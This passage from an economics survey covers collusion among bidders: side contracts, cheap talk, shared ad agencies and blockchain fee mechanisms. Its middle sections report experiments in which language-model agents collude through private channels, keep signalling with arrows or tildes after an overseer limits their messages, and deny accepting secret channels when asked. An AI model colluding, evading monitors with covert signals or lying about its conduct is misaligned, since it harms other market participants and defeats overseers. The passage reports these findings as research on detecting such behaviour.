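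Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest unit of money. The leader deploys a contract that bids $2\varepsilon$ if everyone else deploys a contract that bids $\varepsilon$, and otherwise bids competitively. If the others do so, the leader has the highest bid and gets an item almost free. The others tie, so the auction's tie-breaking rule allocates the remaining items at random.

Suppose there are two items and three bidders with values of 6, 8 and 9, and the highest bidder leads.

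| | Ordinary auction | With the leader's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of the bidder with value 9 | 3 | almost 9 |
| Gain of the bidder with value 8 | 2 | about 4 |
| Gain of the bidder with value 6 | 0 | about 3 |
| Seller's revenue | about 12 | almost 0 |

In the ordinary auction, the two winners each pay just over 6. Under the contract, the middle and lowest bidders each have a 50% chance of winning an item for almost nothing. Both prefer this to the ordinary auction, so they accept. The items' total value to their winners falls only from 17 to an average of 16, so efficiency falls far less than revenue.

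The middle bidder accepts because refusing would bring the price back to 6. The leader cannot ensure this alone, because the lowest bidder must also go back to bidding about 6. But in Landis and Schwartzbach's contract, bidders who would lose the ordinary auction bid zero after a refusal, so the middle bidder could refuse and win the second item for almost nothing. Having the lowest bidder's contract bid 6 instead would fix this at no cost to that bidder, who would either lose or pay exactly what the item is worth to it.

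Any of the three bidders could lead. An earlier version of the work, *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023), points out that the lowest bidder can threaten to bid more than its own value. Here it would threaten to bid just over 8, which would leave the middle bidder with no gain and the highest bidder with a gain of 1. Both therefore prefer the lottery, where they expect 4 and 4.5 respectively. Carrying out the threat would cost the lowest bidder 2, but the contract makes the threat credible.

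In Landis and Schwartzbach's example with values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the highest bidder's expected gain falls from 0.5 to 0.375 if the lowest bidder leads. This is an exception to their description of the scheme as good for every bidder.

Changing to a second-price rule, where every winner pays the highest losing bid, does not help the seller, because the scheme still works under the same condition on values. The scheme needs at least two items, one for the leader and at least one for the lottery.

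### How close together the values must be

Let $k$ be the number of bidders who are sure to get an item, including the leader, and let $p$ be the price in the ordinary auction. A bidder in the lottery with value $v$ will accept if

$$\frac{m-k}{n-k}\,v > v - p$$

Now number the values from lowest to highest, $v_1 < v_2 < \dots < v_n$, so that $p$ is about $v_{n-m}$. The leader can give the other $k-1$ sure items to the bidders with the highest values. The highest value left in the lottery is then at most $v_{n-k+1}$, so everyone accepts if, for some $k < m$,

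$$\frac{v_{n-k+1}}{v_{n-m}} < \frac{n-k}{n-m}$$

In the example, $k = 1$, the left side is 9/6 = 1.5 and the right side is 2.

The scheme fails when values are spread out, because a bidder whose value is far above the price would rather buy the item than risk losing it. If the values were 3, 8 and 9, the middle bidder would gain 5 in the auction but expect only 4 from the lottery.

The leader can sometimes solve this by guaranteeing such a bidder an item. Suppose four bidders with values of 6, 8, 9 and 30 compete for three items, and the bidder at 9 leads. The bidder at 30 gains 24 in the auction, so it would refuse a two-thirds chance of a free item, which is worth 20 to it. If the contract also lets that bidder bid $2\varepsilon$, it is certain to get an item and gains almost 30. The other two bidders enter a lottery for the last item, with expected gains of 3 and 4, compared with 0 and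 2 in the auction. Revenue falls from about 18 to almost nothing. The scheme can also work when some bidders know nothing about it, although they would keep paying the ordinary price.

Landis and Schwartzbach also ask how often the condition holds in large auctions with $m$ items and $n = (1+\alpha)m$ bidders, where $\alpha$ measures excess demand. They conclude that, for values spread evenly over a range, it holds with overwhelming probability if bidders outnumber items by less than 53 percent ($\alpha < 0.53$). For values with a Pareto distribution, where most are near the minimum and a few are much higher, the limit on $\alpha$ rises towards 0.69 as the values become more concentrated.

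The scheme does not stop working at either figure. With a Pareto parameter of 2 and twice as many bidders as items, a leader who hands out half the items faces a typical ratio of 1.41, below a bound of 1.5, so the scheme works even at $\alpha = 1$.

The result for evenly spread values looks too strong. The $i$-th lowest value is on average proportional to $i$, so the left side of the condition is about $(n-k+1)/(n-m)$, slightly above the right side whatever the excess demand. This leaves the most reluctant bidder almost indifferent between the scheme and the auction. With three bidders whose values are evenly spread, two items and the highest bidder leading, the scheme works only half the time. A leader who sees the values before choosing $k$ has more chances to find a $k$ that works, but even mild risk aversion could make a nearly indifferent bidder choose the auction.

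### Whether bidders know each other's values

Blockchains come fairly close to meeting this assumption. The items in the auction are places in the next block, pending transactions are public, and several services estimate the fee needed to get in. In ad auctions, advertisers cannot see their rivals' values, but their agents can learn the usual price and how often a given bid wins.

Commitment can still benefit a bidder when values are private. Wang and Tang (2015), in *Optimal commitments in auctions with incomplete information*, study a first-price auction between two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the usual equilibrium, each bids half its value and gains 0.167 on average. If one bidder, the leader, commits to bidding half the square of its value, the follower's best reply is to bid a third of its own value. The leader then gains 0.203 on average. These bids imply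 that the follower gains about 0.218 and revenue falls from 0.333 to about 0.239.

The best commitment raises the leader's gain to 0.22. Under it, the leader bids zero when its value is low, which encourages the follower to bid less. In one of Wang and Tang's examples, the leader effectively gives up 78 percent of the time and bids above its own value 4 percent of the time. A learning follower would not need to read the commitment. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) reports that a leader can also secure its Stackelberg value against a low-regret agent that has private information.

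### Who commits first

Committing first is usually an advantage, so bidders may compete to do so. On a blockchain, the network determines the order of commitments. Elsewhere, the leader may be the first user to stop adapting and hold their agent to a fixed policy. If two users both do this, their commitments can be incompatible.

A bidder can defeat the lottery by binding itself to refuse before the leader's contract appears. The middle bidder in the main example has no reason to do so, because it would get 2 instead of an expected 4. The highest bidder in the example with values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 does have a reason, because the lowest bidder's threat would leave the highest bidder worse off.

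Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, propose a design that doesn't require players to commit in a particular order. Each player deposits money and submits a rule that sets its action for every combination of the others' actions. A coordinating contract searches for actions that satisfy all the rules at once and carries them out. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma promise to match each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rules. The model selects cooperation because both players prefer it. The design would be harder to apply to bidders, because the model's equilibrium requires everyone to agree on which outcome is best, and each bidder wants to be the one with the guaranteed item.

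### What holds bidders to their contracts

The middle bidder expects to gain 4 from the lottery but could gain almost 8 by secretly bidding $3\varepsilon$ and winning for certain. The contract must therefore either place the bid itself or hold a deposit of more than about 4. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest reputation as another possibility. They also note that deploying a contract uses the same scarce block space that the bidders want, although one contract could serve for many blocks or run on a cheaper blockchain. In a sealed-bid advertising auction, the platform would have to either place the bids through the contract or reveal them.

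Escrows can be vulnerable to commitments. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two escrow designs for online sales. In one, the seller can commit to withholding the item unless the buyer commits to disputing the delivery even after the item arrives, which costs the buyer its deposit. The other design sends disputes to an outside arbiter and withstands this attack.

Enforcement is especially important with learning agents. A no-regret agent that chose its own bids would soon leave the lottery, because it would learn from past rounds that a bid of $3\varepsilon$ would have won every time. Under bribery, by contrast, the payment makes the low bid the agent's best reply. For the lottery to last, the contract has to control the bids and leave the agent to learn only whether to sign.

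Over many rounds, the middle bidder's agent can then learn that signing earns 4 and refusing earns 2. But signing makes a difference only if the lowest bidder signs too, so agents that cannot read the contract may need to experiment to discover the gain.

### What the seller can commit to

The lottery scheme assumes that the seller does not respond, but the seller normally commits first by announcing the auction's rules. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) calls this ability to commit irrevocably a central tenet of mechanism design.

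A minimum bid $r$ helps. In the example with values of 6, 8 and 9, the middle bidder would compare a gain of 2 in the ordinary auction with $(8-r)/2$ in the lottery. Any minimum between 4 and 6 would make it refuse the highest bidder's offer. The lowest bidder's threat would still work, but the seller would collect at least 8 instead of almost nothing. On Ethereum, every transaction in a block must pay a base fee, so the scheme avoids only the tips that users add. However, the network destroys the base fee, so the fee does not protect the income of whoever assembles the block.

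A minimum bid works only if bidders believe the seller will enforce it. *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world* (2023) shows that a seller who expects bidders to distrust its announced minimum does best to announce a minimum of zero. Canetti and colleagues describe a cryptographic method that lets a seller commit to rules without revealing them and still lets bidders check that the seller followed them. A hidden minimum would make the lottery riskier to organize, because the leader could not be sure that a bid of $2\varepsilon$ would qualify.

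The seller also loses the first move if the bidders' contracts are already in place when it sets the rules. For example, a long-lasting contract could commit its users to skip any auction with a minimum bid above a certain level. The seller would then have to choose between a low minimum and fewer bidders.

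## Messages between agents and bidders with a shared operator

A contract can keep a bidder in the lottery even when the bidder would gain by cheating. Agents that can only exchange messages can't bind each other this way. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they cost nothing to send and aren't binding. A company that bids for several advertisers doesn't have to enforce an agreement among them, since it chooses all their bids itself.

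### What cheap talk can do

Messages help most when a game has several equilibria and the players have to settle on one. In the earlier server example, two agents do best by choosing different servers, but they have to decide which of them gets the fast one. If one agent announces that it will take the fast server and the other believes it, the other's best reply is to take the slow server, and the first agent then does best by keeping to its announcement.

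A second-price auction also has several equilibria. In the one that bribery brings about, the low bidder bids zero and the seller earns nothing. The low bidder would lose nothing by agreeing to bid zero without a bribe, but would gain nothing either, so even a tiny bribe would make this outcome more reliable.

Messages help bidders less before a single first-price auction. If the bidders know each other's values, messages can at most let them reach a correlated equilibrium, and Feldman and colleagues proved that the seller earns at least the second-highest value in every such equilibrium.

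When values are private, bidders also want to know which of them values the item most. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction have values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If both bid truthfully, each gains 0.167 on average and the seller earns 0.333. If the bidder with the lower value always bid zero, each would gain 0.333 on average and the seller would earn nothing. But if claiming a high value made the rival bid zero, both bidders would always claim one, and the claims would not show who values the item more. Marshall and Marx's scheme solves this by charging the bidder who reports the highest value.

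Bidders who meet repeatedly can do without the payment by taking turns winning. Each then gains 0.25 per auction, although the item often goes to the bidder who values it less. They can do better by announcing "high" or "low" before each auction, with each bidder allowed to say "high" in at most half the rounds. A bidder who alone says "high" wins, and a coin toss settles the other cases. If each bidder says "high" when its value is above 0.5 and "low" otherwise, each gains about 0.31 per auction. A false "high" leaves the bidder with one fewer to use when it values an item highly.

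Rotation is easier to sustain in a second-price auction than in a first-price one. Agents that can talk could agree on a rotation scheme before the first auction, while learning algorithms that can't communicate might take a long time to find one, or might never find one.

### A chat channel for sellers

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested how language-model agents use a message channel in a double auction, where buyers submit bids and sellers submit asking prices. Five buyers valued each lot of metal at $100, and five sellers valued it at $80. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. The market matched the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint between their bid and ask.

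All the agents in the main comparison ran on GPT-4.1. In ten sessions, each seller could send the other sellers one message per round, and in ten more it could not. The prompt did not suggest using the channel to collude.

Further sessions kept the channel. In some, another agent read the messages, and sellers risked losing their trading licences if it caught them colluding. In others, the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission any agent that failed to maintain healthy profit margins.

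| Sellers' conditions | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate trades, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Channel | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Channel and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Channel and executive's threat | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Channel, overseer and threat | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

The last column estimates the number of trades by dividing total profit by the average profit per trade. Sellers with a channel earned less in total despite the higher price, apparently because buyers often refused their higher asking prices and the number of trades fell by almost half. With only ten sessions per condition, the uncertainty ranges for both price and profit overlap.

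Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but with five buyers and five sellers who each want to trade one lot, any price between $80 and $100 would clear the market. A price slightly above $90 is therefore weak evidence of collusion. The sellers' written reasoning is better evidence. Another model reviewed it and found more attempts to coordinate when the sellers could message each other.

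The executive's threat had a much clearer effect on prices, and the overseer barely offset it. But sellers also learned from the message that management was tracking the average price of their completed trades, so each could have raised its price to satisfy management, without any agreement. The overseer worked better without the threat. After it detected collusion, it limited messages to five characters, and some sellers carried on by sending a single arrow or tilde.

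Prices also varied with the model sellers used. In a separate set of sessions, sellers running on GPT-4.1 traded at an average of $91.44 and those on Claude 3.7 Sonnet at $88.63. A mixed group earned the highest total profit, at $638, so mixing models does not necessarily reduce profit.

Collusion would be easier for bidders in an ordinary auction than for these sellers. A buyer here could refuse a high price, but an auctioneer has to accept the highest bid, however low, unless the rules set a minimum.

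### Price fixing on a simulated exchange

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar market in which three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds through sealed bids and could send private messages to anyone. The instructions told them to maximize profit, explained how to send messages and said they could stay silent, but did not suggest coordination.

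Agents running on each of the 13 models proposed price floors or similar schemes in some games. Some sellers also arranged to take turns getting the best trade. One seller running on Grok 4 told the others which prices to ask so that it would win the round. OpenAI's o3 model read the logs and scored each game from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19 percent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 percent for Grok 4.

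These scores measure what agents wrote, and the post does not compare prices with those in games without messages. In some of the flagged conversations, a buyer and a seller agreed on a price, which is ordinary bargaining in many markets. The instructions also said that a separate system handled risk checks, which may have made the agents less cautious. Still, within eight rounds the agents proposed the kind of rotation schemes that theory predicts.

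### Agents that planned to collude and then did not

An agreement to collude does not always change what agents do. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents that shared a task, such as scheduling meetings or transferring hospital patients. It compared teams in which two members had a private channel with teams that had only a public one.

The study measured each agent's regret, which here means how much more the agent could have earned by changing only its own action. The pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's. A separate model also scored the pair's messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

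| Change after adding a private channel | Ordinary instructions | Told to maximize the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 |
| Collusion score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 |

The first figure, 11 of 19, is weak evidence that a channel alone leads to collusion, because about half the models would show a rise by chance if the channel had no effect. Nakamura and colleagues also point out that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to communicate.

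Scores based on messages were a poor match for scores based on actions. Agents that planned collusion in their messages often chose ordinary actions, a pattern the researchers call "collusion on paper". They may sometimes have lacked the power to carry out their plans. In the hospital task, groups that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually achieved their aims, while groups of department agents often did not.

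In a task about assigning software work, colluders sometimes left themselves worse off when they tried to manipulate the rest of the team, because they all went for the same job. Bidders face the same difficulty. They may readily agree to keep prices low, but they also have to agree on who gives up an item that several of them want.

### Whether agents accept a private channel

The previous experiments gave agents a channel, but *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) let agents refuse one. The agents played Liar's Bar, a bluffing game for four players. An agent that accepted the channel had to choose a partner, and the channel opened only if the partner accepted too.

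The standard offer described the channel as secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models in the main test accepted it every time. The other two always refused it, but often accepted a neutral version that didn't mention the unfairness. Four newer models, tested later, also accepted the neutral version.

| Model | Accepts a channel described as unfair | Accepts a channel described neutrally |
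|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% |

Someone who wanted agents to collude would have no reason to call the channel unfair, so the second column is probably the better guide to how agents would behave in that case. Removing the instruction to maximize points and survival made little difference to most models. GPT-4.1 still accepted the channel every time, while DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 68 percent of the time. An explicit ethical warning brought acceptance close to zero in all the larger models.

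One unwilling partner can block a channel. GPT-4.1 always accepted, but only 30 percent of its channels opened because it often chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a market, an agent that was refused could ask another agent.

Zeng and Rudzicz also observed small open models playing with access to the channel. About 80 percent of messages revealed the sender's cards, and about 74 percent included a promise not to challenge the partner's bluffs. The partners mostly kept these promises. Their rate of challenging other players fell from 98 to 31 percent, and their average score tripled. No contract enforced the promises, but the partners played many games together. Sharing cards and holding back challenges resemble bidders revealing their values and not bidding against each other.

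A user may not find out about such a channel by asking. When asked in follow-up tests whether they had accepted, the newer models denied it in 72 of 456 cases. Nearly all the denials came when the questioner could not check the record.

None of these four experiments gave bidders in an ordinary first-price or second-price auction a channel of their own, so they do not show how much revenue a seller would lose. All four supplied or offered agents a channel, and Agrawal and colleagues expected capable models to take its presence as a hint. The experiments involved only a few agents and at most a few dozen rounds or games, far fewer than advertising agents play. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, and they may be better at coordinating or more reluctant to do it. The experiments do show that language-model agents, unlike earlier learning algorithms, can propose workable schemes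 in words without being told to collude. Agents might also hide signals in innocent-looking messages.

### One intermediary for several advertisers

In common agency, one intermediary, such as a marketing agency or an automated bidder, acts for several advertisers in the same auction. *From Mad Men to Maths Men* (Decarolis and Rovigatti, 2019) gives an example in which three advertisers bid 4, 3 and 1 for one advertising slot in a second-price auction. If each has its own intermediary, the first wins and pays 3. If the first two share an intermediary, it can withhold the bid of 3, and the first advertiser pays 1. The second advertiser would have lost anyway, so it has no immediate reason to leave the intermediary.

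A shared intermediary can also divide the market by stopping its clients from bidding on each other's brand names. Companies often bid to show their ads when people search for a rival's brand. They might all save money if each bid only on its own name, but each is tempted to bid on the others'.

Decarolis and Rovigatti measured the effect using data on nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions from 2014 to 2017. Intermediaries handled about 75 percent of the slots sold, and most of these intermediaries belonged to one of seven large networks. When networks bought agencies, concentration rose more in some markets than in others, so the researchers could compare revenue across markets. The average rise in concentration reduced Google's revenue by about 11 percent. The loss came from lower prices per click, with no sign of fewer keywords or searches.

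This evidence comes from a real market, unlike most of the experiments with learning agents. But it does not isolate the effect of coordinated bids, because larger networks may also choose keywords better or have more bargaining power. It is also a short-run estimate. Google later made changes, including to its minimum prices and the number of slots, that could have recovered some of the loss.

Decarolis and Rovigatti argue that this practice is generally legal in the United States and the European Union, because the intermediary is an independent company that decides for itself how to bid. One exception is a "hub and spoke" cartel, in which advertisers agree to use the same intermediary to coordinate prices.

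### Marketing agencies in search auctions

Search engines usually sell several slots at once, which gives an agency more ways to lower prices. In the generalized second-price auction, the highest bidder gets the best slot, the next gets the second-best, and each pays the bid just below its own for every click. Another format, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, charges each bidder for the value that the others lose because it takes part. If $x_k$ is the number of clicks in slot $k$ and $b^t$ is the $t$-th highest bid, the winner of slot $k$ among $n$ bidders pays

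$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{n} b^{t}\,(x_{t-1} - x_t)$$

where $x_n$ is zero if the last bidder gets no slot. Truthful bidding is dominant in the VCG mechanism but not in the generalized second-price auction.

Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2020), in *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions*, analyse what happens when an agency bids for some of the advertisers in each format. They assume that independent advertisers in the generalized second-price auction bid

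$$b_i = v_i - \frac{x_i}{x_{i-1}}\,(v_i - b_{i+1})$$

At this bid, an advertiser is indifferent between keeping its slot at the current price and moving up one slot at a price equal to its own bid. Each bid therefore depends on the one below it. Without an agency, these bids give the seller the same revenue as the VCG mechanism.

In their main example, five advertisers compete for four slots, and an agency represents the ones with values of 5 and 3 per click.

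| Value per click | Clicks in the slot | Bid without an agency | Bid with the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (agency) | 20 | above 3.15 | above 2.80 |
| 4 | 10 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
| 3 (agency) | 5 | 2.30 | just over 1.60 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| Seller's revenue | | 96 | 82 |

The agency lowers its weaker client's bid from 2.30 to just over 1.60. The independent advertiser in the slot above then pays 0.70 less for each of its 10 clicks. That advertiser now has less reason to want the top slot, so it lowers its own bid from 3.15 to 2.80, which saves the agency's stronger client 0.35 on each of 20 clicks. Each of the two price drops reduces the seller's revenue by 7.

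Under the VCG mechanism, the independent advertisers keep bidding truthfully, so the second step does not happen. The agency lowers its weaker client's bid from 3 to just over 2, and revenue falls to 86. The generalized second-price auction would also raise 86 if the agency chose only bids that an outsider could mistake for ordinary competition. Decarolis and colleagues prove that this equivalence holds generally. They also prove that if the agency does not restrict its bids in this way, the VCG mechanism raises at least as much as the generalized second-price auction whenever the slots go to the same advertisers in both. This is surprising because economists usually consider the VCG mechanism especially vulnerable to collusion.

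The agency also has to keep its clients from leaving. In the model, each client compares its payoff with what it would earn by leaving while the rest of the agency stayed together. In another of the paper's examples, an agency could raise its clients' total payoff from 650 to 655 by moving one of them to a lower slot. But that client would then earn 145, less than the 150 it would earn by leaving. The model allows no payments between clients, so the agency cannot compensate the client and leaves it where it is.

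Under the VCG mechanism, this constraint keeps every slot with the right advertiser, so only revenue falls. Under the generalized second-price auction, efficiency can fall too. An agency that can use transfers may have more freedom. *The Power of Media Agencies in Ad Auctions* (2022) describes earlier work by Lorenzon in which an agency controls all three bidders for two slots and shares the gain equally among them.

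Larger agencies reduce revenue more. If one agency represents everyone except the advertiser with a value of 3, revenue falls from 96 to 60, even with bids that look competitive. When the gaps between values and between slots are equal, an agency also reduces revenue more if its clients have low values or are adjacent in the ranking. A low bid matters more because it affects the prices of all the slots above it.

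Competition between agencies helps only in some cases. When one agency represents the two advertisers with the highest values and another the two with the lowest, Decarolis and colleagues put revenue at 88, although the rule that produced 60 for a single agency gives 78. If the first agency instead represents the first and fourth advertisers and the second agency represents the second and fifth, no stable set of bids exists. The second agency wants its weaker client to bid zero, so the first wants the fourth advertiser to bid just above zero. The second agency can then cheaply outbid the fourth advertiser, so the bids are likely to keep cycling.

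These results assume that everyone knows all the values. In practice, an agency would have to learn how independent advertisers respond, though it could do this with an algorithm that maximizes its clients' joint profit.

### When bidders maximize value instead of profit

Many automated bidders try to win as much value as possible without spending more than that value in total. They may bid above an item's value, since bargains in some auctions offset losses in others. *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple way to coordinate such bidders in repeated second-price auctions. In each auction, only the group member with the highest value bids, and the others bid zero.

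Let $v_{(1)}$ and $v_{(2)}$ be the highest and second-highest values among the $N$ members, and let $d$ be the highest outside bid. When all members draw their values from the same distribution, the key quantity is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[(v_{(2)} - d)^+ - (d - v_{(1)})^+\right]$$

where the plus sign means that negative amounts count as zero. The first term is the saving when the second member no longer pushes up the price. The second is the most that the active member can lose by overbidding and winning at a price above its value. If $\Delta$ is not negative, coordination raises each member's average profit by at least $\Delta/N$ per auction, whatever overbidding algorithm the members use. With four members and all values and outside bids spread evenly between 0 and 1, $\Delta$ is 1/6, so each gains at least 0.04. If $\Delta$ is negative, coordination can hurt the members under some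 algorithms.

These bidders use the money they save to win more auctions, whereas profit-maximizing bidders would keep it. Guan and colleagues prove that for a common family of bidding algorithms, coordination never lowers the members' total value in the long run. When $\Delta$ is not negative, no other way of coordinating does better, and the active member eventually bids high enough to win almost every auction.

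In a simulation with two members, coordination raised their total value per auction only from 0.643 to 0.666, but it raised their profit from −0.011 to 0.220. Their payments to the seller (value minus profit) therefore fell from 0.654 to 0.446. With only one active member, the price cannot exceed the outside bid, which averaged 0.45. The seller must have lost almost a third of its revenue, or more.

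A simulation based on real advertising prices gave a different pattern. Four members raised their total value from 0.620 to 0.928. Their payments also rose, from 0.660 to 0.773, because they won many auctions that the outside bidder would otherwise have won. But the seller lost what that bidder would have paid, so these figures do not show whether the seller's revenue rose or fell. The data did not identify bidders, and the researchers drew the members' values at random from past winning prices.

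Two assumptions limit the result. The outside bids come from a fixed distribution, so outsiders never learn to respond. The coordinator also knows each member's true value. If it had to ask members for their values, they would have a reason to exaggerate, as in cheap talk. When members have different value distributions, the group can gain while some members lose, and those members might demand compensation.

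### When the platform supplies the bidding software

An outside agency that coordinates its clients' bids is a side arrangement, because the auction's rules treat the clients as separate bidders. It is less clear whether coordination counts as a side arrangement when the same company runs the auction and the bidding software. *Large-Scale Auto-bidding with Nash Equilibrium Constraints* (2025) describes a platform that assigns every advertiser its own bidding agent. Existing methods usually choose each agent's bids as if the others' bids were fixed, and the paper criticizes them for ignoring how the agents together affect the platform's results.

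If a platform coordinates advertisers' bidding agents, its software becomes part of the mechanism. Advertisers submit goals and budgets instead of bids, and the platform's software and auction rules turn these into an allocation and payments. Shared control of the agents is then the platform's design choice, and a platform that earns money from the auction has little reason to use that control to lower bids. The risk shifts to the advertisers, who cannot easily check whether the software is bidding in their interest.

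Advertisers may protect themselves by choosing what to reveal. The survey *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024) covers work by Perlroth and Mehta on platforms that can change the rules after seeing the bids, for example by raising a minimum price. Advertisers then prefer to give the software an average target instead of the most they would pay for each additional result. If the platform accepted only that maximum, advertisers would understate it so much that the platform would earn less.

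Running the bidding software does not guarantee a platform high bids either. *PlatformBid* (2026), a benchmark for bidding agents designed from the platform's point of view, includes a minimum price because advertisers may collectively lower their bids, particularly when rewards are rare. If separate agents learned to do this on their own, it would be tacit collusion.

The same software can be part of one mechanism and a side arrangement in another. If a platform's bidding tool coordinates its clients' bids on a competitor's exchange, the competitor's rules do not cover this coordination, and the competitor bears the loss.

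Platforms also have a commercial reason to replace outside agencies. According to the American Economic Association, some platforms were considering offering their own bidding tools so that advertisers could bypass them. Decarolis warned that this could help platforms keep their monopoly power, because advertisers would lose the agencies that bargained prices down.

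## What collusion-proof can mean and what is impossible

The second-price auction is truthful, but a bribe, a contract or a shared agency can cost the seller much or all of the revenue. A designer who wants a mechanism to withstand such arrangements must decide who may collude, what they may exchange and what they know about each other. These choices lead to different definitions of collusion-proof, some so strict that only a mechanism that never sells anything meets them.

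### Collusion among bidders

Two common definitions of collusion-proof differ in whether colluders can pay each other. *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) traces both to work by Goldberg and Hartline. Below, $C$ denotes a coalition of bidders, $v_C$ its members' true values, $b_C$ any other bids they might submit, and $b_{-C}$ everyone else's bids.

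A mechanism is group strategyproof if no coalition can help one of its members without hurting another. That is, no $b_C$ satisfies

$$u_i(b_C, b_{-C}) \ \ge\ u_i(v_C, b_{-C}) \quad \text{for every } i \in C$$

with a strict inequality for at least one member. A mechanism is $t$-truthful if no coalition of up to $t$ members can raise its total payoff:

$$\sum_{i\in C} u_i(v_C, b_{-C}) \ \ge\ \sum_{i\in C} u_i(b_C, b_{-C}) \quad \text{whenever } |C| \le t$$

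Only the coalition's total payoff matters, because members can use transfers to divide any gain. With $t = 1$ the condition is ordinary truthfulness, and it becomes stricter as $t$ grows. It is also stricter than group strategyproofness for coalitions of the same size, since a change that helps one member and hurts nobody always raises the total.

The second-price auction with values of 1 and 0.5 fails both tests. If the low bidder bids zero, the high bidder gains 0.5 and the low bidder loses nothing. The auction passes a weaker version of group strategyproofness, which rules out only joint changes in bids that help every member. It passes because a losing bidder gains nothing without a transfer. But if the high bidder pays the low bidder 0.05 to bid zero, both gain, so the weaker version does not protect against agents that can pay each other.

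The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort proposed a third definition, for colluders who do not know each other's values. A coordinator offers the colluders a side contract that sets their bids and the transfers between them based on the values they report. The contract must give each colluder a reason to report truthfully, leave each at least as well off as without it, and have transfers that add up to zero. A mechanism is collusion-proof in this sense if no such contract improves on having none.

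The second-price auction fails this test too. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the side contract, the bidder who reports the higher value wins the item for nothing and pays the other a third of the reported value. A bidder with value $v$ who reports $r$ expects

$$r\left(v - \frac{r}{3}\right) + \frac{1 - r^2}{6}$$

if the other is honest. This is largest at $r = v$, where it equals $v^2/2 + 1/6$. Without the contract the bidder would expect $v^2/2$, so every bidder gains 1/6 whatever its value, and the seller's revenue falls from 1/3 to zero.

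A mechanism that is $t$-truthful for coalitions of every size also meets Laffont and Martimort's definition, but the reverse does not hold. The implication holds because colluders who must get each other to reveal private information honestly can't do better than colluders who already know it. Their definition is not clearly stronger or weaker than group strategyproofness, since it allows transfers between colluders but also makes collusion harder by keeping their information private.

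Kudva and colleagues use an even stricter benchmark, in which colluders act as one bidder who sees every bid, moves money freely and can pass items between members. A shared operator that knows its clients' values comes close to being such a bidder.

### Auctions in which the seller can collude

The discussion so far assumes an honest seller. The sharpest results come from blockchains, where the party that assembles the next block auctions the places in it and can join a side deal. Much of the literature calls this party the miner, although Ethereum no longer uses mining.

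A transaction fee mechanism is the set of rules for such an auction. Users submit bids, and the block producer chooses which to include. The blockchain's software then determines which of the included transactions to confirm, what each user pays, and how much of that the producer receives. It can burn (destroy) the rest. Nobody can tamper with the software, but the producer can see the bids, leave some out and add fake ones.

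*Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Chung and Shi, 2021) explains that this research concentrates on deals between producers and users because large producers are well known and easy to find, while users come and go and would struggle to find each other.

Chung, Roughgarden and Shi (2024), in *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, compare the main requirements:

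- **User incentive compatible:** each user has a dominant strategy of bidding as the rules intend, provided the producer follows them. In a truthful mechanism, this means bidding one's true value.
- **Miner incentive compatible:** whatever the bids, the producer earns most by including the ones the rules prescribe and adding no fake bids.
- **$c$-side-contract-proof:** no coalition of the producer and between one and $c$ users can raise its total payoff by departing from the rules, whatever everyone else bids.
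- **Globally side-contract-proof:** the producer and all the users together cannot raise their total payoff by departing from the rules.
- **Off-chain-agreement-proof:** there is some rule $\sigma$ for turning a user's value into a single bid, no higher than that value, such that the whole group's payoff is as large as possible when every user bids $\sigma(v)$ and the producer includes the prescribed bids.

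The whole group's payoff is the value of the confirmed transactions minus the money burned, because payments from users to the producer stay within the group. If a block producer ran the second-price auction with values of 1 and 0.5 and kept the payment, the auction would satisfy some of these requirements but not others.

| Requirement | Most tempting deviation | Deviators' total payoff | Verdict |
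|---|---|---|---|
| User incentive compatible | None | No gain | Passes |
| Miner incentive compatible | Producer adds a fake bid of 0.99 | Rises from 0.5 to 0.99 | Fails |
| 1-side-contract-proof | Low bidder raises its bid to 0.99 | Rises from 0.5 to 0.99 | Fails |
| Globally side-contract-proof | None | Already at its maximum of 1 | Passes |
| Off-chain-agreement-proof | None | Already at its maximum of 1 | Passes |

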